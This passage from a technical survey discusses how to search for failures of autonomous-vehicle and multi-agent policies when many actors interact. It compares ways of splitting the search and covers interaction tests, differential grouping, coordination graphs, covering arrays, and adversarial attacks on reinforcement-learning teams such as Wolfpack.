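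The differences are small, and the one between two and six vehicles could be chance. The method also aims to move vehicles closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight, rather than to maximise collisions directly, so the drop may only mean that meeting these aims predicts collisions less well as the number of vehicles grows.

### Which split hides which failure

The table applies the main types of split to four examples:

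- Shared cause: two cars brake on ice. The crash needs both, though each car's braking already brings the ego vehicle closer to one.
- Deleted actor: car 1 speeds up, and the ego vehicle stops in the path of car 2.
- Group conflict: four cars at a crossroads all give way.
- Offsetting effects: the car ahead slows while the car behind speeds up.

"Always" means no number of runs will produce the failure. "In practice" means the search can produce it, but perhaps not within a realistic budget. "Misjudged" means the search can find the failure but gets its probability wrong, and "not hidden" means the split itself is no obstacle.

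| Split | Shared cause | Deleted actor | Group conflict | Offsetting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair tables with a fixed rule | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Pair tables with a trained correction | In practice | In practice | Not hidden | In practice |
| Full scene, one disturbed actor per run | Always | Not hidden | Not hidden | Always |
| Full scene, one disturbed actor per step | Misjudged | Not hidden | Not hidden | In practice |
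| Full scene, independent proposals | Misjudged | Not hidden | Not hidden | In practice |
| Full scene, one policy per actor | Misjudged | Not hidden | Not hidden | In practice |

The entries for pair tables with a fixed rule assume that the combined estimate is exactly zero on the way to the failure. If some unrelated risk keeps it above zero, the search will occasionally try the right disturbances by accident, so "always" in those entries should be read as "in practice". The search can report the group conflict only if the tester counts it as a failure. A tester who looks only for collisions will record the deadlock at the crossroads as a safe run, whatever the search method.

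Keeping every actor in the simulation removes two of the four problems, even if the search disturbs only one actor per run. But the tester can no longer use small tables, because the state again includes every car.

### What a trained correction can recover

In their survey, Corso and colleagues propose using the trained correction to account for interactions that a simple combining rule misses. Its training runs include all the actors, so it can in principle learn about any failure the full simulation can produce. How soon it learns about a failure depends on how often that failure occurs in training.

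This favours low-order failures. The deadlock at the crossroads needs no disturbance, so it appears in every run from that starting position. In the left-turn scene, a medium speed-up by one particular car at one particular step occurs in 1 in 100 natural runs. If such a speed-up makes the ego vehicle stop in another car's path, a few thousand training runs will contain dozens of examples.

Failures of order two are much rarer. Major disturbances to two particular cars, each at a particular step, occur together in one in a million natural runs. If each can come at any of five steps, they occur together in about one run in 40,000. When the pair values are close to zero, the search has little to guide it and draws these disturbances at roughly their natural rates. The correction is therefore most useful for failures in which one actor misbehaves and the others only need to be present.

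If the simulator leaves out a shared cause such as ice, more training can't correct for it. The full simulation draws each car's disturbances independently, just as the pair subproblems do, so the correction learns the failure probability without ice. The tester has to change the probability model before training the correction.

### The case for splitting

If disturbances are independent, failures that one actor can cause alone will usually account for most of the risk. Suppose each of four cars has one dangerous disturbance with probability 0.001 at a given step, and every pair of cars also has a coordinated failure that needs both disturbances. The single-car failures have a total probability of about 0.004, and the six coordinated failures have a total of about 0.000006, or 0.15% of that. If a tenth of each car's disturbances come from a cause that disturbs all four cars at once, the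 probability that two or more cars are disturbed rises to about 3% of the single-car total. Either way, a tester with little time should look for the single-car failures first.

Splitting also makes these failures easier to find. Suppose a crash needs one car to toggle its turn signal while the other three drive normally. A search that picks uniformly at random from the 2,401 joint disturbances has a 1 in 2,401 chance of choosing the right one on each try. If the search disturbs only that car, it has seven options and the chance rises to 1 in 7.

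Joint searches without good guidance can easily find nothing. Lee and colleagues gave plain Monte Carlo sampling the same computing time as adaptive stress testing, and the sampling found no near mid-air collisions at any budget they tried, even with two aircraft. In the five-car scene, the split search by Corso and colleagues also found collisions far more often than plain sampling did. These experiments show that guidance matters, but not how much of the gain comes from splitting, because neither compares a split search with an equally sophisticated joint one.

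Failures with one disturbed actor are also easier to explain. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their method with up to three adversarial vehicles and no rules about which one should cause the crash. It produced collisions in 93% of scenes, but 43.6% of scenes had more than one collision, which makes it hard to tell what the ego vehicle did wrong.

There is less evidence on how many real failures one actor can cause alone. Corso and colleagues didn't count such failures in the five-car scene. In the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues rarely found a near-collision with a single cause. More often several things went wrong together, such as both aircraft turning towards each other while one also changed altitude at a bad moment.

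## Finding which actors interact and searching them together

A tester can combine joint and separate searches when only a few actors affect one another's danger. The tester first identifies those actors, then searches them together and each of the others alone.

### Testing two actors with four runs

To test whether two actors interact, the tester runs the simulation four times from the same state: with neither actor disturbed, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. If f is the measured outcome, the interaction is

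I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

Suppose the ego vehicle misses the nearest car by 10 metres with no disturbance, by 7 metres if car 1 brakes, and by 8 metres if car 2 speeds up. If the effects added up, the two disturbances together would leave 5 metres. If the simulation gives 1 metre instead, I = 1 − 7 − 8 + 10 = −4, so the combination brings the ego vehicle 4 metres closer to a collision than the sum of the separate effects would.

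The test can detect an interaction that separate searches miss. In the toy problem where the distance to failure is 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁), changing either number alone from 0 to 2 leaves the distance at 3. Changing both reduces it to 1, so I = 1 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −2. In the example where the car ahead slows while the car behind speeds up, each disturbance alone lowers the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, but both together raise it to 0.4, so I = 0.4 − 0.0005 − 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.4.

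A result of zero proves much less. If the tester of the toy problem tries x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, the four distances are 4, 3, 4 and 3, and I is zero. In traffic, a driving policy might brake for car 1 and stop in the path of car 2. If car 2 is 200 metres away, it has time to stop and the test finds no interaction. If it is 20 metres away, the same two disturbances cause a crash. The tester therefore has to repeat the test at different states, and with disturbances of different sizes and timings.

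The test can also give false alarms. Suppose two cars have no influence on each other. Braking reduces the gap to car 1 from 10 metres to 4, and speeding up reduces the gap to car 2 from 12 metres to 5. The distance to the nearest car is then 10 metres with no disturbance, 4 with the first, 5 with the second and 4 with both, so I = 5. If we instead calculate I for the gap to each car separately, it is zero both times. Random noise can also cause false alarms. If each of the four outcomes is an average with a standard error of half a metre, the standard error of I is one metre.

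### Differential grouping

The test comes from research on optimising functions with very many variables. Omidvar, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Co-Evolution With Differential Grouping for Large Scale Optimization*, used it to decide which variables a co-evolutionary search should keep in the same population. They start from functions that are sums of terms with no variables in common. In such a function, changing one variable has the same effect whatever the value of a variable in another term. If the effect differs, the two variables must share a term. Rearranging this condition gives I ≠ 0, which an older method, LINC-R, had used as a rule of thumb on problems with up to 40 variables.

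For the function x₁² + λx₁x₂ + x₂², changing the variables by δ₁ and δ₂ gives I = λδ₁δ₂, because the contributions of the squares cancel and only that of the shared term, λx₁x₂, remains.

Differential grouping tests the first variable against all the others and groups it with every variable that interacts with it. It then removes the group and starts again with the next remaining variable. For 1,000 variables in 20 groups of 50, this takes 21,000 function evaluations. If no variables interact, it takes 1,001,000, because each pass removes only one variable. The method grouped all the interacting variables correctly on 13 of 20 benchmark functions.

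The results depend on the threshold, which is how far from zero *I* must be to count as an interaction. On one benchmark, lowering the threshold from 0.001 to 0.000001, where rounding errors can be mistaken for interactions, cut accuracy from 100% to 25.6%. On another, raising it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 58.2%. *A Global Information Based Adaptive Threshold for Grouping Large Scale Optimization Problems* (Chen, Zhang and Liang, 2018) sets the threshold from the results for all pairs of variables instead of fixing it in advance. A traffic simulator would need a similar adjustment for its random noise.

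The method did badly on most versions of the Rosenbrock function, in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours in a chain. On a chain of all 1,000 variables, it grouped 8.2% of them correctly. Omidvar and colleagues left the cause to later work, but the way the algorithm forms groups may explain it. It groups the first two variables and removes them, which cuts the link between the second and the third. With the highest threshold, it produced exactly 500 groups, the number you would get by cutting the chain into pairs. A line of cars has the same structure, since each car reacts mainly to the one ahead.

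### Merging actors and overlapping groups

One remedy is to group all actors that are linked directly or through other actors. If only cars 1 and 2 interact in the left-turn scene, the tester gets one two-car subproblem with 49 choices per step and two single-car subproblems with seven each, instead of one problem with 2,401. But in a line of ten cars where each interacts with the next, this method puts all ten back in one group.

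Overlapping groups avoid this. Cars 1 and 2 form one group, cars 2 and 3 another, and so on. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024) extends differential grouping to problems whose parts share variables. If the tester doesn't know which actors interact, the groups can be all pairs or all triples. For ten actors with six disturbances each, the number of choices per step is as follows.

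| Actors disturbed in the step | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 60 |
| Exactly two | 1,620 |
| Exactly three | 25,920 |
| Any number, including none | 282,475,249 |

Trying every pair of disturbances at one step is quick, but varying their timing makes the search take much longer. If each of the two disturbances can come at any of 19 steps, there are about 585,000 combinations, and with three disturbances there are about 178 million. At one simulation per second, the pairs would take a week and the triples more than five years.

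The values from overlapping groups need a different combining rule, because adding them would count some actors twice. Let vᵢ be the failure probability with only the ego vehicle and actor i present, and vᵢⱼ the probability with actors i and j both present. A natural estimate is

v ≈ Σ vᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ − vᵢ − vⱼ.

The correction cᵢⱼ is calculated like the four-run test, but with actors present or absent instead of disturbed or undisturbed. The value with both actors absent is zero because the ego vehicle has no other actor to collide with. If the ego vehicle stops for car 1 in the path of car 2, the values for each car alone can both be zero while v₁₂ is 0.3, and the correction is then 0.3. If car 1 prevents a collision with car 2 by blocking the junction, the correction is negative.

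The estimate can still fail when the outcome depends on three or more actors together. Suppose car 2 alone has a failure probability of 0.2, either car 1 or car 3 would prevent that collision, and cars 1 and 3 pose no danger themselves. The corrections for cars 1 and 2 and for cars 2 and 3 are then −0.2 each, and the correction for cars 1 and 3 is zero. The estimate for all three cars is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, but the true probability is zero. For the deadlock at the crossroads, which needs all four cars, every term is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

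With the grid from the left-turn study, a table for the ego vehicle and two other cars takes about six gigabytes. Tables for all 45 pairs of ten actors would take about 260 gigabytes, which is feasible, but tables for all 120 groups of three would take about 630 terabytes.

A joint search on a merged group can start from the results of the separate searches, for example by combining each actor's most dangerous disturbances. This helps when each disturbance already brings the scene closer to failure. When disturbances offset each other, the separate searches have discarded the ones that matter, so some starting points should come from pairs with a large interaction. Starting from a crash that one actor causes alone also gives the joint search no information about coordination. To identify such crashes, the tester can rerun each failure with one actor's disturbances removed at a time. If the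 failure disappears every time, it depended on all the actors' disturbances.

### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph applies the same idea to a value function. Each actor is a point in the graph, and a line joins two actors whose choices affect each other's results. The total value is a sum over the points and the lines:

Q(s, a) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢ, s) + Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ, s).

*Deep Coordination Graphs* credits the idea to work by Guestrin and others in 2002. If no lines connect the actors, the formula reduces to the sum used by VDN. In the game where two actors both learn to wait, each actor's own term for acting is −6 and the joint term for acting together is 20, which gives the correct total of 8. The joint term is the interaction: 8 − (−6) − (−6) + 0 = 20.

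The best action for one actor now depends on what its neighbours do, so the actors choose by passing messages. For each action a neighbour might take, an actor sends that neighbour the best total that its own side of the graph could then achieve. After several rounds, every actor picks the action with the highest total. The messages are guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no loops, although subtracting the average from each message often makes them converge on graphs with loops too. For ten actors with seven options each and all 45 pairs connected, one round takes on the order of 5,000 operations, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 282 million joint actions.

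Learning 45 separate payoff tables would require each pair to try all its combinations. *Deep Coordination Graphs* instead shares one network across all pairs, so experience with one pair also trains the network for the others. In tests where predators had to catch prey together, it was the only one of the compared methods that solved the harder versions.

The designer usually draws the graph in advance, which assumes they know who interacts with whom. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) lists later methods, such as CASEC and SOP-CG, that learn a sparse graph and adapt it to the situation. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the graph's lines with weights that an attention network computes from the agents' current observations. Weights that change with the situation suit traffic, where two cars may interact at a junction but not before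 it.

These methods look for the best joint action, but a failure search may need to sample disturbances in proportion to their danger. A sum over pairs makes this easy if none of its terms is negative. The search picks a pair with probability equal to its share of the estimate, draws that pair's disturbances jointly, and draws the other actors' disturbances from their natural probabilities. This extends the method of Feng and colleagues from one vehicle at a time to two. For ten actors, it needs 45 lists of 49 numbers, one for each pair.

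### Covering arrays and what software faults suggest

One run can test many pairs of disturbances at once, so it is wasteful to give each pair its own run. A t-way covering array is a list of tests in which, for any t inputs, every combination of their values appears at least once. Suppose each of three cars can brake or not. Four tests cover all the pairs: no car brakes, only cars 1 and 2 brake, only cars 1 and 3 brake, and only cars 2 and 3 brake. For any two cars, all four combinations of braking and not braking occur.

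If every input has v values, a t-way array needs at least vᵗ tests. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that real arrays take up to two or three times as many. For ten actors with seven options each, that means roughly 100 to 150 tests for pairs and 700 to 1,000 for triples.

This saving has drawbacks for failure search. In a typical row of such an array, eight or nine of the ten actors do something unusual at once. Using the probabilities from the left-turn scene, the chance of such a row occurring naturally is below 10⁻¹⁶. The other disturbances can also hide the effect of the pair of interest, for example by making the ego vehicle stop early. A covering array can quickly show that some combination leads to a crash, but the tester then has to remove disturbances one by one to find which ones mattered.

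How large should t be? Kuhn and colleagues looked at how many conditions it took to trigger known software failures:

- In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions.
- In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.
- In 329 error reports from a NASA data system, one condition was enough for 67% of failures, two for 93% and three for 98%.

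Testing all pairs finds a smaller share of faults in some other systems. In planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it detected over 80% of the bugs that affected whether plans were correct or could be found at all, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that the share ranges from 50% to 97% across studies. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations and cites several studies in which this found every fault that exhaustive testing did.

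These figures may not carry over to interacting agents, for several reasons besides the difference between inputs and actors. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well for real-time software and other software that depends on sequences of events, and driving depends on both timing and order. They also assume that inputs have a few distinct values, whereas acceleration is continuous. Many software faults occur only when explicit conditions in the code are met, but a crash between agents can develop gradually as each reacts to the others.

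The data also come from failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and failures that depend on many conditions are probably the hardest to notice and explain. One of the six studies summarised in NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* tested the inputs to a TCAS module in which researchers had planted errors. Because it tested only software inputs, it can't show how many aircraft it takes to cause a failure.

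### Searches that disturb a chosen group

Recent methods for generating dangerous traffic usually choose which vehicles to disturb without testing whether those vehicles interact. According to *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), these methods typically pick the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle, so they rarely explore dangers that begin with a distant vehicle. Wang and colleagues use a risk score to narrow the candidates, and a model trained on knowledge of past collisions then picks the primary vehicle and up to two support vehicles. With ten candidates, there are 460 possible ways to assign these roles.

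ScenGE, the driving method in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, first uses a language model to propose one adversary. It then scores each of ten background vehicles by comparing its recorded path with the paths of the ego vehicle and the adversary, giving more weight to recent moments. The four highest-scoring vehicles become collaborators, and the method alters 60% of each one's path, centred on its highest-scoring moment.

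ScenGE caused collisions in 82% of runs, averaged over three driving policies, compared with 75.1% for the best earlier method. Dropping the preference for recent moments lowered its rate to 78.2%. The ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, don't test choosing vehicles at random or by distance, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributes. They compare two, four and six collaborators, but not zero. The small drop in LMDrive's driving score is the only result that Compares ScenGE with a single adversary.

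Research on teams of cooperating agents has better comparisons between disturbing one agent and several. In these studies, the disturbed agents belong to the team under test, and the attacks aim for the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams playing StarCraft II. At every step, an evolutionary search uses a learned estimate of the team's value to choose the agents to disturb and their worst joint action at the same time. The attack then alters what those agents observe to push them towards that action. The table shows how often teams trained with QMIX won. The last column is the win rate we would expect with two disturbed agents if disturbing each one lowered the win rate as much as disturbing a single agent did.

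| Team | None disturbed | One disturbed | Two disturbed | Two, if losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical units | 97% | 84% | 29% | 71% |
| Five units of two types | 97% | 52% | 10% | 7% |
| Eight units of two types | 90% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine units of two types | 90% | 35% | 6% | 0% |

Only the identical units show a clear interaction. Perhaps they can compensate for one disturbed teammate but not for two. In the mixed teams, disturbing one agent does so much damage that disturbing a second can add little. Each figure comes from 32 games, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

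In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) choose the group by how agents would respond to an attack on a teammate.

1. Pick one agent at random and make it take the action that is worst for the team.
2. Calculate how the other agents' value functions would have to change to make up for the loss.
3. Turn the old and new values into action probabilities and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.
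4. Over the next three steps, disturb the m agents with the largest divergence.

The attack thus targets the agents most likely to help the first one. Without an attack, ordinary QMIX teams won 98.7% of games on average over six scenarios. They won 69.6% against an earlier attack that disturbs one agent at a time, and 39.4% against Wolfpack. The single-agent attack did more damage in one scenario, where teams won 72.4% of games against it and 84.4% against Wolfpack.

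The averages overstate the benefit of choosing a coordinated group, because the attack budget counts time steps, not disturbed agents. With three follow-up agents, one Wolfpack attack changes up to ten actions in four steps, while disturbing one agent per step changes at most four. The ablation that replaces the selection rule with the m agents nearest to the first is a fairer check of the rule, because both versions disturb the same number of agents. Attacking the nearest agents did less damage.

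Lee, Hwang and colleagues also varied m, including m = 1, which disturbs one agent at a time. They measured how well teams trained against each version later withstood the standard attack, not how much damage each version did, so their results are only indirect evidence about how many agents a tester should disturb. In a scenario with eight identical units, teams trained with m = 3 did best, and teams trained with m = 4 did worse.

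For large systems, even choosing the group is hard. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the k agents whose failure does the most harm is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The paper's method adds agents to the group one at a time and estimates the harm from ordinary runs, so it doesn't have to train a new adversary for every candidate group. It found more damaging groups than the alternative methods in 17 of 18 tasks. One version always adds the agent that looks most harmful next, so it can miss two agents that are harmless alone but dangerous together.
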